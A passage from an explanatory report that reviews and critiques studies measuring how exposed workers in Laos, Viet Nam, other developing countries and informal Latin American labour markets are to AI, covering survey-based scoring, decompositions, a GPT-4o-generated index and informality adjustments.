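The samples have about 2,500 workers each, and the gap between the two countries is statistically significant. But part of the gap must come from comparing all of Laos with only urban Viet Nam. About 40% of Lao workers are skilled farm, forestry or fishery workers, compared with 4% in urban Viet Nam. A comparison of urban workers in both countries would have been fairer, but the paper does not report one.

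The paper also states that women are slightly more affected than men in both countries. Its averages show this only for Viet Nam, and the difference is not statistically significant in either country. The evidence for age differences is stronger. In urban Viet Nam, people aged 25 to 34 have the highest scores. The researchers note that these workers are more often in services, where their tasks include calculations. Young Lao workers more often have physically demanding jobs.

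### Will AI replace these workers or change their jobs?

Carbonero and colleagues used the mean and spread of an occupation's scores much as the ILO index later did. They interpreted a high mean as a risk of displacement, or substitution, and a wide spread as potential for transformation.

Combining the two gives four groups, with names from earlier work by Fossen and Sorgner (2019):

| | Low average score | High average score |
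|---|---|---|
| **Wide spread** | "Rising stars": little displacement, much transformation | "Machine terrain": both |
| **Narrow spread** | "Human terrain": little of either | "Collapsing": displacement without transformation |

Many of the most common jobs in urban Viet Nam are in the machine terrain. Among these, textile machine operators have the highest average and the widest spread, so the researchers expect factories to reorganise the work and keep some of the workers. Builders who put up building frames are in the human terrain. In Laos, subsistence farmers are by far the largest group and fall near the middle on both measures.

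Hardly any occupation in either country counts as "collapsing" or a "rising star". This may be largely a result of the survey questions rather than a sign that few workers will be displaced. Questions about databases, data entry and searching the internet score highest, while those about telephones, customers, supervising, learning new things and repetitive tasks score below zero. Nearly every office worker does both kinds of task, so occupations with a high average score usually have a wide spread of scores too. To count as collapsing, a clerk would have to enter data all day but hardly ever use the phone, deal with people or learn anything new.

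The high score for textile machine operators is also puzzling. Operating heavy machines scores −1.49 and short, repetitive tasks score −1.41, so the operators' high average must come from other answers, which the paper does not identify. The high score may partly be due to chance, because the Vietnamese sample averages only about 19 people for each of the 130 occupation groups at this level of ISCO-08.

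*GenAI may transform millions of jobs in Viet Nam* (baochinhphu.vn, 2026) reports on a newer study that puts 11.5 million workers, or one in five, in occupations that generative AI could affect. Only about a million, or less than 2% of the workforce, are in highly automatable jobs. These figures cover the whole country and a different technology, so they do not contradict the machine terrain result, but they make it harder to treat that result as a forecast for today.

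### Is it better than a crosswalk?

Carbonero and colleagues also transferred the American scores directly with a crosswalk and plotted the results for both countries. They saw no clear pattern and no clear difference between the countries, and concluded that direct transfer is too noisy to be useful.

The paper's own method can give the same occupation very different scores in different countries. The results look plausible in some respects. Shop salespeople score fairly high in both the United States and urban Viet Nam, and labourers score low in both, while the pattern in Laos differs more from the American one.

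But a clear pattern doesn't prove that the scores are accurate, especially if the choice of questions produces part of it. The paper has no data on who in Laos or Viet Nam later used machine learning, lost a job or earned more, so it cannot show which set of scores better predicts these outcomes. It does show that using local answers changes the results substantially.

### What the matching can repair

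The method accounts well for differences in what people with the same job title do in different countries. If Lao shop workers rarely handle bills, their scores fall. The method also avoids most of the problems with crosswalks, and it can score occupations that do not exist in the United States. Researchers could replace the 2018 ratings with newer ones without interviewing anyone again.

The method cannot detect differences in how people do the same activity. Someone who fills out bills by hand and someone who does it on a screen both answer yes, although software could take over the second person's work far more easily. Carbonero and colleagues argue that such detailed activities are fairly universal. That is plausible for calculating a price, but less so for activities that depend on equipment. The raters judged American descriptions, and by the third step their judgements are used as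 the scores for every country.

The questions also leave out much of what people do. Fifteen of the 44 are about computers and software, but none is about planting, cooking, caring for a child or bargaining with a supplier. For a subsistence farmer, the survey records little more than that the work is hard and involves lifting. The researchers warn that the short list can make the matching imprecise, and they would like surveys to cover more tasks.

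Some of the question scores are hard to believe. Calculating prices scores 0.96 and using fractions or percentages scores 0.59, but "any other multiplication or division" scores −1.20, below driving a vehicle. Reading reports scores 1.24 but reading manuals scores −0.74, perhaps because the word "operating" makes the question about manuals resemble descriptions of work with machinery. SBERT measures whether two texts are about similar things, not whether a machine could do both of the tasks they describe.

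Averaging makes such errors worse. Each question's score draws on all 2,069 activities, including those barely related to it, so the 44 raw scores end up close together. Standardising then stretches the small differences between them, real or accidental. Carbonero and colleagues criticise the method of Arntz and colleagues for producing scores that vary too little, but they acknowledge that their own averaging greatly reduces the spread within occupations. They add that this does not change how occupations compare.

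The scores also reflect the AI of 2018. Software programming scores −0.19, and work that takes half an hour of thinking scores −0.13, both slightly below average. The original ratings were lower for activities that required long chains of reasoning, which made sense for the systems of the time. With current ratings, programming would score much higher, and the gap between Laos and urban Viet Nam would probably be wider.

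### Would a national task list be better?

A country could instead describe its own jobs in detail, as the United States does with O\*NET. Neither Laos nor Viet Nam has such a database. Carbonero and colleagues considered a related option, asking experts to rate one country's jobs, but thought it would be expensive and would help only that country. Poland's task list, which the ILO used, gives much more detail than 44 questions can.

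A national list could include the farming, cooking and bargaining that STEP leaves out. But it would usually have one description per occupation, so it would describe a tailor in an export factory and one working at home the same way, while survey answers could show the difference. Countries with large informal workforces may therefore do better to add a few dozen task questions to their labour force survey, which already reaches farmers and the self-employed, before building a full database.

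## Scoring individual workers, and predicting the countries without data

Carbonero and colleagues used survey answers to score workers in two countries. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages*, by the economists Piotr Lewandowski, Karol Madoń and Albert Park, takes a similar approach for 53 countries and predicts scores for another 55 that have no suitable survey. If its main result is right, fixed scores make poorer countries look considerably more exposed than they are.

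### From American abilities to workers' answers

The starting point is the AIOE, which scores an occupation by the abilities it requires. PIAAC asks people what they do at work, not which abilities they need, so Lewandowski and colleagues looked for answers that could stand in for each ability. They took about 4,700 American workers and 18 of the survey's questions, and fitted this equation for each ability j:

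Y(j,o) = Σ β(j,n) × Q(n,i) + ε(i)

Y(j,o) is how much occupation o needs ability j, measured as O\*NET's importance rating multiplied by its level rating. Q(n,i) is worker i's answer to question n, and ε(i) is the part the answers don't predict. The weight β(j,n) is how strongly an answer goes with the ability. Most questions have five possible answers, from "never" to "every day". Each answer has its own weight, and "never" counts as zero.

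They then cut the 52 abilities to 35 and linked each one to between three and eight questions. They describe the 35 as strongly related to AI, but they dropped an ability only if its AI exposure was low and the questions also predicted it poorly, so static strength and stamina stayed in. Dropping the other 17 hardly changes the scores for American occupations, which correlate at 0.98 with the originals.

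The second equation scores every worker in every survey:

AIE(i) = [1 ÷ K(o)] × Σ A(j) × [Σ β(j,n) × Q(n,i)]

The inner sum predicts how much of ability j the worker's job requires. A(j) is the ability's exposure to AI, taken from the AIOE, and K(o) is the number of abilities relevant to the occupation. The results are in US standard deviations, with the average American worker at 0.

A worker's memorisation score, for example, depends on how often they use email, give presentations and plan their own activities. Daily email adds 0.072 and daily planning adds 0.093, so a worker who does both but never gives presentations scores 0.165. Multiplying that by memorisation's AI exposure of 0.84 gives 0.139. Without email, the result would be 0.078. Email predicts memorisation because American occupations that involve a lot of email also tend to need a good memory. A trader in Accra who remembers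 forty customers' debts but has no email account would get a low memorisation score.

Across broad groups of American occupations, the new scores correlate at 0.91 with the AIOE and at 0.92 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, so 18 questions can reproduce the American ranking well. This is not very surprising, because the weights were chosen to fit American occupations, and it doesn't test the scores in other countries. The weights come from differences between occupations, such as accountants and builders. Using them to score accountants in both Nairobi and Chicago assumes that the same answers mean the same thing within an occupation and in another country.

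STEP and the Chinese survey use simpler questions, so the countries they cover have their own set of weights. This affects the ranking a good deal. When Lewandowski and colleagues scored every country with only the simpler questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.69 with the ranking from the fullest data. They do not report how large the gap between rich and poor countries would be if every country were scored this way.

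Scoring individual workers has a clear advantage for small traders whom a survey codes as managers. The AIOE scores these traders like executives. With individual scoring, a trader who supervises nobody, gives no presentations and reads no reports would score much lower than an executive with the same code.

### Tasks or job mix?

The poorest countries in the sample average about 0.5 US standard deviations below the United States when scored with fixed American values, and 0.8 below when scored from workers' own answers. Most of the variation between countries is among managers, professionals and technicians, whose scores rise clearly with national income. Clerks score highest in every income group, and the scores of labourers and others in elementary jobs have no consistent relationship with income. A fixed score is therefore a bigger problem for managers than for clerks.

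To separate tasks from job mix, the paper uses a shift-share decomposition. This invented example has two groups of workers:

| | Share in the US | Score in the US | Share in country C | Score in country C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 60% | 0.6 | 40% | −0.1 |
| Manual workers | 40% | −0.9 | 60% | −1.1 |
| Average | | 0 | | −0.70 |

The gap of −0.70 has three parts:

- **Tasks within occupations.** Keep the American job mix and change only the scores: 0.6 × (−0.7) + 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.50.
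- **Job mix.** Keep the American scores and change only the shares: (−0.2) × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.9) = −0.30.
- **Interaction.** Multiply the two changes: (−0.2) × (−0.7) + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.10.

The interaction is positive because office workers have the largest drop in score and country C has fewer of them. The first two parts alone add up to −0.80, which overstates the gap.

Lewandowski and colleagues did this for every country and then calculated how much each part contributes to the variance between countries:

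contribution of a part = covariance(part, total gap) ÷ variance(total gap)

Tasks within occupations account for 78%, job mix for 31% and the interaction for −9%. The paper's introduction gives 78% and 22%, apparently by counting the interaction as part of job mix.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the gap. If American scores alone put the poorest countries 0.5 below the United States, local tasks add only 0.3, or less than 40% of the full 0.8. This may be partly because 34 of the 53 countries are high-income. Rich countries have fairly similar job mixes, so tasks probably account for most of the variation among them. But according to the paper, the task part is especially large in low- and middle-income countries, which doesn't fit this explanation.

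The share also changed a lot between versions. It was about 47% in the March 2025 version, *Workers’ exposure to AI across development* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025), and 78% in the October version, which adds three surveyed countries but does not explain the rise. The Asian Development Bank's edition, *Workers’ Exposure to Artificial Intelligence Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2026), keeps the October version's headline results. Counting tasks widens the gap in every version, but the exact share varies too much to rely on.

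Two choices probably push the share up. The decomposition uses two-digit occupation groups, and even broader ones for five countries. For example, "Teaching professionals" includes both university lecturers and primary school teachers. If a poorer country has fewer lecturers, its average teacher will do less research and write fewer reports. The method will count this as a difference in tasks, although it comes from a difference in job mix.

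The other choice is to leave out skilled farm workers in every country, because STEP misses most of them. Without farmers, the job mix of a country such as Laos is much closer to the American one, so differences in job mix can explain less of the remaining gap. The 78% therefore applies only to workers outside farming.

### Computer use and literacy

Lewandowski and colleagues used regressions on about 170,000 workers to see which kinds of workers and countries have high scores, controlling for detailed occupation group, industry, sex and age. The share of workers in the same industry and country who use a computer strongly predicted a worker's score. That share is 75% in the United States and 58% in China. Closing a gap of that size raises average exposure by 0.10, about 15% of the difference in exposure between the two countries. The relationship is steepest where more than 60% of workers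 use computers.

PIAAC and STEP test people's reading, and workers at the top literacy levels have exposure scores 0.13 higher than comparable workers at level 2, the lower-middle level. Workers with tertiary education score 0.40 higher on exposure than those with primary education in the same occupation group. Fixed scores had shown almost no education gap within occupation groups.

The new scores also change how women compare with men. Women score 0.11 higher than men when the regression doesn't control for occupation, but 0.13 lower than men in the same occupation group. So women more often hold exposed jobs, but report doing less of the exposed work than men in similar jobs.

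The paper then estimates how much each factor contributes to the variance between countries. These estimates depend on which measure of national development the regression includes. The table shows the results with income per person and with the World Bank's Human Capital Index, which combines schooling, test scores and health.

| Contribution to variance between countries, % | With income per person | With the Human Capital Index |
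|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 41.0 | 24.0 |
| Workers' education, literacy, age and sex | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Occupations | 19.5 | 19.2 |
| Characteristics of firms | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| National development measure | 0.8 | 15.8 |
| Survey period | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Unexplained | 15.5 | 14.3 |

Literacy alone accounts for about 10%. Computer use is the largest single factor in both columns, but its contribution is two-fifths smaller in the column with the Human Capital Index, where the two human capital rows together contribute more. Countries with many computers also have better schools, and 53 countries are too few to separate the two effects cleanly. The regressions cover even fewer because some countries, including Laos, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and China, lack the necessary data.

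An earlier summary in Polish, *Ekspozycja pracowników na sztuczną inteligencję (SI) a poziom rozwoju gospodarczego* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025), attributed 50% to 64% of the differences in AI exposure to differences in digital technology and 11% to human capital. Later work has supported the ranking of these two factors more than the figures themselves.

### Email on both sides of the equation

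Computer use also helps to produce the scores it is supposed to explain. Of the 35 abilities, 31 depend on the question about email and three on the one about programming, and 32 depend on at least one of the two. None depends on the question about spreadsheets, although it is on the list of 18. In the version for STEP and the Chinese survey, all 35 depend on email, computer use, spreadsheets and programming.

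Part of the relationship between computer use and exposure scores is built into how the scores are calculated. A country where few people use email at work gets lower scores, and computer use is nearly always low there too. Similarly, if a researcher measured households' wealth partly by whether they owned a car, petrol consumption would explain some of the variation in measured wealth simply because car owners buy petrol.

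The published weights indicate roughly how much this matters. Multiplying each weight by the ability's AI exposure and adding the results gives an answer's contribution to a worker's score before the final division. Using email every day contributes about 0.96. Among the other daily activities in the survey, only solving problems that take half an hour of thought (1.21) and planning one's own activities (1.19) contribute more. In the STEP version, the email question has the largest effect.

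Using email less than once a month adds 0.99 to the score, about the same as using it every day. The score therefore depends on whether someone uses email, but hardly on how much of the job it takes up. One likely reason is that the first equation has no constant term, so the weights have to account for the average level of each ability as well as the differences between workers.

To defend the wider gap, Lewandowski and colleagues calculated scores for American occupations from the survey questions and assigned those scores to workers in every country. The results were nearly the same as with the AIOE, so the wider gap must come from differences in people's answers, not from replacing O\*NET's abilities with survey questions. But the check doesn't show which answers produce the wider gap. It would give the same result if workers in Ghana and the United States differed only in their use of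 email.

They also measure computer use by industry and country rather than by individual, and argue that a single worker's decisions barely affect this measure. This reasonably answers the worry that people with exposed tasks choose to use computers. It doesn't help when comparing countries, because low average computer use and low average email use are much the same fact. They also argue that earlier research, too, found technology to be the main reason the rewards to skill differ between countries. This makes their conclusion more plausible, but it is evidence about wages rather than AI exposure.

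A more direct test would be to rebuild the scores without the questions about computers and see how much of the gap remains, but the paper doesn't report one. The literacy result is more reliable, because the literacy test score is not part of the exposure score.

### The ILO's correction for 46 countries

In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek and colleagues made a separate correction to the ILO index for differences in tasks. They used PIAAC data for 31 countries and STEP data for 15, and fitted this model to occupation groups:

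exposure = f₁(CU) + f₂(RM) + f₃(NRA) + f₄(NRI) + ε

CU is computer use, RM is routine manual work, NRA is non-routine analytical work and NRI is non-routine interpersonal work. Each f is a smooth curve, so exposure can rise with a task up to a point and then level off. The model estimates which tasks usually go with a high ILO score, then gives each occupation in each country a new score based only on its tasks. A country's adjusted exposure is the average of these scores over its workers.

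After the adjustment, exposure rises much more steadily with national income. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall well down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore move up. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that workers in the poorer countries do fewer digital and analytical tasks in some of the jobs that the index labels as exposed.

The circularity is more serious here. For STEP workers, the other three measures are themselves straight-line predictions from computer use. Replacing each measure with its prediction gives:

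exposure = f₁(CU) + f₂(a₂ + b₂CU) + f₃(a₃ + b₃CU) + f₄(a₄ + b₄CU)

Only one explanatory variable remains, so nurses and shopkeepers in Laos would get the same adjusted score if their average computer use were the same. In the paper's examples, scores fall in three countries, all with STEP data, and rise in two with PIAAC data, where the measures come from workers' own answers. The adjustment for Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka therefore shows that people there use computers less than people in similar jobs elsewhere.

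Gmyrek and colleagues had good reasons for relying on computer use. The questions about it have the same wording in both surveys and almost everyone answers them, whereas the answers about reading and other tasks are hard to compare. They cite the finding by Caunedo and colleagues that the predictions correlate strongly with measures built directly from STEP. They acknowledge that the predictions and the different survey dates account for part of the gap between income groups, but think the gap is too persistent for these to explain all of it. They also describe computer use and analytical work as empirically distinct, which may be true in PIAAC but can't be true of the STEP predictions.

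The paper has evidence that avoids this problem from seven PIAAC countries, which have both detailed occupation codes and workers' own answers. The relationship between the ILO score and people's tasks is quite similar across them. The main exception is Chile, where people do more interpersonal work at every level of exposure. But all seven are high-income countries, so they can't show whether the pattern holds in Ghana.

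Gmyrek and colleagues say their results reinforce those of Lewandowski and colleagues. The two studies use different exposure scores and statistical methods, but they share most of their survey data and both depend heavily on computer use, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent studies would be.

The correction also does not change the ILO's main figures. The gradients depend on the spread of task scores as well as the mean, and the paper does not reclassify occupations by their local tasks.

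### Does a job without a computer have less potential exposure?

Even if low computer use fully explained the gap, the gap might not measure what AI *could* do. A bricklayer doesn't use email at work because the job involves little writing, so a language model has little to offer. A district health officer may not use email because she writes her reports by hand. AI writes reports well, so her potential exposure is high even though adoption is slow.

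Both studies tend to treat the health officer like the bricklayer. The STEP version of the measure by Lewandowski and colleagues shows this most clearly, because it also includes questions about reading reports and filling out forms. Since email use has its own weight, someone who does this work on paper scores lower than someone who does the same work and also uses email.

Some reduction in exposure scores for low computer use is justified if exposure means what AI could do with a job as it is organised today. AI can't easily summarise records that exist only on paper, and an office without computers may have organised its work so that few people write anything long. Computers also change the tasks in a job. An accountant who no longer adds up columns by hand has more time for analysis.

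People no longer need a desk and a keyboard to use AI. A nurse can photograph a handwritten chart with a phone, and a shopkeeper who reads with difficulty can ask a question aloud. Speech and image recognition were already among the ten applications behind the AIOE. STEP, conducted mostly between 2012 and 2014, asked whether a person's work required email, so a trader who takes orders through a messaging app would answer no.

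The low scores in poorer countries are therefore best read as a mixture of lower potential and slower adoption, though neither study measures the share of each. Elsewhere in their paper, Gmyrek and colleagues also adjust for internet access, which they treat as a condition for adopting AI. They sensibly keep that adjustment separate from the one for tasks. Applying both to the same workers would count some of the missing technology twice.

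The mixture also affects comparisons over time. Between the early or mid-2010s and 2022–2023, average exposure rose in 12 of the 13 rich countries that Lewandowski and colleagues could compare, with Hungary as the exception. Slovakia and Italy had the largest increases. Because the paper held AI's capabilities fixed, the rise reflects changes in what people said they did at work, mainly greater computer use. If poorer countries follow the same path, their exposure could rise quickly without any change in AI or in the jobs people hold.

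Neither study determines whether AI would replace these workers or help them. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that the effect on inequality depends on which it does. Higher-skilled workers are more exposed even within an occupation, so earnings gaps may narrow if AI replaces skilled work and widen if it makes skilled workers more productive.

### Predictions for India, Brazil and other countries without surveys

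Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that the skills surveys cover only 53 countries. Lewandowski and colleagues predict scores for 55 more, including India, Brazil, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa.

The researchers fitted a separate model for each of eight broad occupation groups, using 70 observations from the surveyed countries, some of which have two survey rounds. The predictors are national figures such as income per person, internet use, university enrolment, urbanisation and trade. To choose predictors, they repeatedly left out one country, predicted its score from the others and kept the models that did best. This sensibly guards against models that fit the surveyed countries but fail elsewhere.

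The models work much better for some jobs than for others. They account for 84% of the variation among managers and about three-quarters among professionals and technicians. The figure is 57% for clerks and for craft workers, 39% for service and sales workers, 38% for machine operators and 25% for elementary occupations. The predictions are generally least reliable for the kinds of work most common in poorer countries. These figures measure the models' fit in the surveyed countries, and the fit is likely to be worse in countries that were not surveyed.

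Some of the coefficients look strange. For professionals, each additional percentage point of the population with electricity lowers predicted exposure by 0.010 US standard deviations. If two countries were alike except that electricity reached everyone in one and only half the population in the other, the model would predict that professionals in the country with less electricity were more exposed by half a US standard deviation. That is more than half the gap between the poorest countries and the United States. A model with odd coefficients can still predict well if its variables usually move together, but its predictions may be badly wrong for a country with an unusual combination of them.

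India is the most important case because of its size. Sri Lanka is the only South Asian country with a survey, and its data cover towns in the early 2010s. The prediction for Indian sales workers therefore rests mainly on how such jobs vary among countries in Europe, Latin America and East Asia. For sub-Saharan Africa, the surveys cover only Kenya and Ghana. Lewandowski and colleagues chose not to predict scores for any country poorer than Kenya, whose income per person averaged $2,687 at international prices in 2011–2016. This avoids the most extreme extrapolation but excludes many of the countries where fixed scores are hardest to trust.

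Combining survey scores, predictions and employment data for 94 countries gives a global distribution:

| Share of workers, % | Low and lower-middle income | Upper-middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter | 16.7 | 24.2 | 59.1 |
| Least exposed quarter | 61.8 | 26.2 | 11.9 |
| All workers | 40.2 | 34.0 | 25.9 |

Skilled farm workers have no scores here either. The paper reports that its data represent about 89% of global employment, but this seems to count every worker in the countries covered, including the farmers without scores. If farmers have low exposure, as most other measures suggest, adding them would put even more of the least exposed quarter in poorer countries.

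The predicted scores also aren't evidence that exposure rises with income or internet use, since the models calculate them from those figures. A government in one of the 55 countries can reasonably use the prediction for managers or professionals as a first guess, but the prediction for street sellers or cleaners is little more than an average of what such workers reported in other countries.

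## Informal workers in Latin American surveys and Kenyan small firms

Street sellers' exposure scores are hard to predict, and their work is also hard to fit under a single job title. A woman who sells from a cart buys and carries her stock, sets prices, serves customers and keeps track of who owes her money. A supermarket chain splits this work between buyers, porters, cashiers and bookkeepers, who have different occupation codes, but the street seller has one code and therefore one exposure score for all of it.

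### Tamales or socks

A street vendor's occupation code can depend on what she sells. ISCO-08 groups street sellers of ready-to-eat food with sales workers, such as shop assistants and cashiers, but puts people who sell other goods in the street in a separate group of street workers. Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America*, averaged the ILO's 2023 scores over broad groups like these and got 0.38 for sales workers and 0.22 for street workers. If a vendor switched from selling tamales to selling socks, her measured exposure would fall by about two-fifths, although her working day would hardly change.

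Countries also seem to apply the distinction differently. Street workers make up about 2.5% of employment in the surveys for Ecuador and Peru, but 0.00% in Bolivia, where three-quarters of jobs are informal. Bolivia has street vendors, so its survey presumably counts them as sales workers.

Neither 0.38 nor 0.22 comes from looking at what a vendor does. In this invented example, she works ten hours a day:

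| Task | Score | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Buying stock at the wholesale market | 0.25 | 2 |
| Carrying it and setting up | 0.05 | 1 |
| Selling | 0.20 | 6.5 |
| Keeping track of cash and debts | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Her score is 0.28 if each task counts equally, as in the ILO index, and 0.22 if tasks are weighted by the hours they take. Neither method is clearly better, because the half hour she spends on debts may decide whether she makes any money that week.

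Many people also have more than one job. A man might farm for most of the year and drive a motorcycle taxi after the harvest. Exposure studies normally score only the main job, so his exposure score can depend on the month of the interview.

Unpaid family workers are also hard to score accurately. The survey may record a teenager who minds her parents' shop after school as a sales worker, which gives her the same score as a full-time shop assistant. Questions about tasks would show the difference, but STEP reached few of the rural areas where much of this work takes place.

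### GENOE: asking GPT-4o a hundred times

Ciaschi and colleagues compared formal and informal workers on four indices: the AIOE, the IMF's C-AIOE, the ILO's 2023 index and the AI Generated Index of Occupational Exposure (GENOE). Benítez-Rueda and Parrado introduced GENOE in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024). They gave GPT-4o the name and O\*NET task list of each American occupation and asked how likely AI was to replace the occupation within one, five and ten years. They asked 100 times per occupation, each time in a new session with a random setting for how varied the answers could be, and averaged the results.

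The average score was 0.28 for one year, 0.38 for five and 0.44 for ten. GPT-4o rated each occupation as a whole, so its scores could reflect whether people would accept a machine in the role. It gave judges a one-year score of 0.08 and telephone operators 0.92. When Benítez-Rueda and Parrado had it rate tasks one at a time, the five-year average rose from 0.38 to 0.56.

GPT-4o gave consistent answers when asked 100 times, but they could still be wrong. The one-year forecast period ended in August 2025, and far fewer than a quarter of jobs had disappeared by then. Benítez-Rueda and Parrado say that exposure doesn't translate directly into job losses, although they define the index as the likelihood of replacement. GENOE is safer to use for ranking jobs than for predicting how many will disappear.

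GENOE's ranking is also doubtful as a measure of AI exposure, because it seems to reflect mostly how easily machines of any kind could replace a worker. When Benítez-Rueda and Parrado asked GPT-4o the same question about other technologies, such as robots and ordinary software, the five-year average was 0.34, close to the 0.38 for AI, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95. Factory machine operators score high on GENOE and lawyers fairly low, whereas the AIOE puts lawyers well above machine operators. Across the broad occupation groups that Ciaschi and colleagues use, the correlation between the two indices is only 0.03.

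### The formal-informal gap in 14 countries

The household surveys used in the comparison date from 2018 to 2023 and cover 14 Latin American countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Colombia and Argentina. Ciaschi and colleagues counted a job as informal if the worker was self-employed, an unpaid family worker or an employee of a firm with five or fewer workers. By that definition, 52% of jobs were informal in the average country, ranging from 29% in Chile to 75% in Bolivia. The figure for the United States was 13%.

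Only seven of the surveys had detailed occupation codes. To include the others, the researchers sorted workers into 40 broad occupation groups and gave each worker their group's average score. They report that detailed codes give much the same results in the seven countries that have them.

The four indices use different scales, so the last two columns of this table divide each gap by the difference in score between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring occupation groups.

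| Index | Formal | Informal | Gap | Gap as share of range | Same, with a legal definition of informality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOE | 6.02 | 5.77 | 0.25 | 20% | 20% |
| ILO, 2023 | 0.309 | 0.238 | 0.071 | 12% | 13% |
| C-AIOE | 4.50 | 4.46 | 0.04 | 2% | 5% |
| GENOE | 0.288 | 0.272 | 0.016 | 3% | 5% |

Formal workers score higher on every index, but the gap is very small on the C-AIOE and GENOE, the two meant to measure replacement. The gap is small there because these indices rank some occupations differently. For example, teachers, who mostly have formal jobs, score higher than sales workers, who include market sellers, on the AIOE (6.43 versus 6.11) but lower on GENOE (0.17 versus 0.41). Whether informal workers look sheltered from AI depends a good deal on which of these two groups an index ranks higher.

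Unpaid family workers have the lowest AIOE of any type of worker but the highest GENOE score, at 0.292. Employers have the lowest GENOE score, at 0.261. It is hard to believe that AI is more likely to replace a shopkeeper's unpaid daughter than a paid employee, since replacing her would save no wages.

In Mexico, Benítez-Rueda and Parrado found that the exposure gap between formal and informal workers narrows as the forecast gets longer. Formal workers score 0.306 and informal workers 0.274 at one year, compared with 0.487 and 0.476 at ten years. If GPT-4o's forecasts are right, most of the protection that informal workers seem to have is temporary.

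### Chile, Mexico and Peru

Azuara, Ripani and Torres (2024), in *AI and the Increase of Productivity and Labor Inequality in Latin America*, found larger gaps using the β score of Eloundou and colleagues, which counts tasks that a language model could speed up. They used surveys from around 2022 and counted workers as formal if they paid into social security. The table shows the average percentage of exposed tasks.

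| | Formal | Informal | Gap, human ratings | Gap, GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 25.2 | 20.5 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Mexico | 29.4 | 21.1 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Peru | 32.1 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 15.1 |

Azuara and colleagues suggest that the gap is widest in Peru because about 70% of its workers are informal, and that language models are easier to adopt in formal workplaces. Adoption may well be easier there, but that can't explain these numbers, because a β score contains no information about a worker's employer.

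A simpler explanation is that formal jobs are spread across different occupations in Peru and Chile. Peru's formal workers score higher than Chile's, even though Peru is poorer. Formal jobs are scarce in Peru, and teachers, officials and office staff probably hold a large share of them, whereas many Chilean cleaners and drivers have formal jobs too. If Peru brought its cleaners and drivers into social security, the average score of its formal workers would fall and the gap would probably shrink, even if everyone's work stayed the same.

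The researchers then scaled the scores down for local conditions. They compared each country with the United States on eight indicators, including literacy, years of schooling, internet use and how readily firms take up technology. The resulting factors were 0.86 for Chile, 0.76 for Mexico and 0.71 for Peru. In Peru, the adjustment reduces the formal-informal gap from 16.0 points to about 11.4.

But everyone in a country gets the same factor. A bank in Lima and a potato seller in a mountain village both keep 71% of their original scores, although the bank surely has better internet and more software. The adjustment lowers Peru's overall exposure score, but it can't show how informal workers differ from formal ones.

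### If informal workers described their own tasks

Because each occupation has a fixed score, these gaps come entirely from the mix of occupations. Ciaschi and colleagues suggest that the gap partly reflects informal workers' limited use of digital tools. That could explain why some occupations score low, but the surveys can't show whether an informal accountant uses fewer digital tools than a formal one.

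If exposure scores reflected the tasks informal workers actually do, the gap between formal and informal workers could widen or narrow. An informal bookkeeper with paper ledgers would probably score lower than one at a bank, but a self-employed tailor who also takes orders and chases late payments might score higher than one in a factory. The gap on the ILO index is 0.071. It would grow to about 0.12 if informal workers scored 0.05 lower than formal workers in the same occupations, and shrink to about 0.02 if they scored 0.05 higher.

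Ciaschi and colleagues came close to testing this. Using PIAAC data, they estimated how American workers' AIOE scores relate to their education, age, sex and tasks such as reading, writing, planning and computer use. They then predicted scores for Chilean workers from the same information. The predictions for the two countries were broadly similar within occupation groups, which they take as support for using American scores in Latin America.

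This is decent evidence for Chile, but Chile has the lowest informality of the 14 countries, so it represents countries like Bolivia or Honduras poorly. The comparison also doesn't separate formal from informal workers. PIAAC records whether people are self-employed and how many people work at their workplace, and it has also covered Ecuador, Mexico and Peru. Researchers could therefore compare formal and informal workers in the same broad occupations without a new survey, although the samples for any one occupation would be small.

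Instead, Ciaschi and colleagues adjusted the scores by assumption. They reasoned that AI will spread more slowly where workers are informal, belong to a union or earn very little compared with Americans in the same occupation. Their formula moves a worker's score towards the lowest score in the economy:

adjusted score = lowest + (score − lowest) × (1 − τ × φ)

Here φ (phi) is the average of three scores, for informality, union membership and low relative wages. The first two are either 0 or 1, and the third can be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. τ (tau) sets the strength of the adjustment, and the published example for Brazil uses the maximum, 1.

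An informal sales worker who is in no union and whose relative wage is not especially low has a φ of one-third. The formula therefore lowers her AIOE from 6.11 to 5.85, a third of the way to the lowest group's 5.33. That drop of 0.26 is about as large as the whole measured gap between formal and informal workers, and it comes entirely from the formula. It is reasonable to expect small informal firms to adopt AI slowly, since they have little capital, but the size of the adjustment is not based on any data about informal firms.

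### When cheaper AI creates informal work

Informal work also matters because many people who lose formal jobs end up in it. Ciaschi and colleagues simulated what would happen if AI displaced 10% of workers in the seven countries with detailed occupation codes. If all of the displaced workers became unemployed, average labour income would fall by 11.5%, and the share of workers below the poverty line would rise from 9.8% to 19.9%. If they all found informal work instead, income would fall by less than 3%, and the share below the line would rise to 10.9%. The 10% is an assumption, and the simulation leaves out new jobs and productivity gains.

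Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, modelled the movement between formal and informal work directly. In their model of a typical Latin American economy, half of all work is informal. Formal firms make goods that can be traded abroad, using machinery, workers and imported AI. Informal firms provide local goods and services using only labour. People can move freely between the two, so wages are the same in both. The price of AI then falls by 1%, which has three main effects:

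1. Formal firms use more AI and need fewer workers for each unit they produce. This pushes people towards informal work.
2. Formal firms' costs fall, so they produce more and invest in machinery. This creates formal jobs.
3. Households have more income and spend some of it on informal goods and services. This creates informal jobs.

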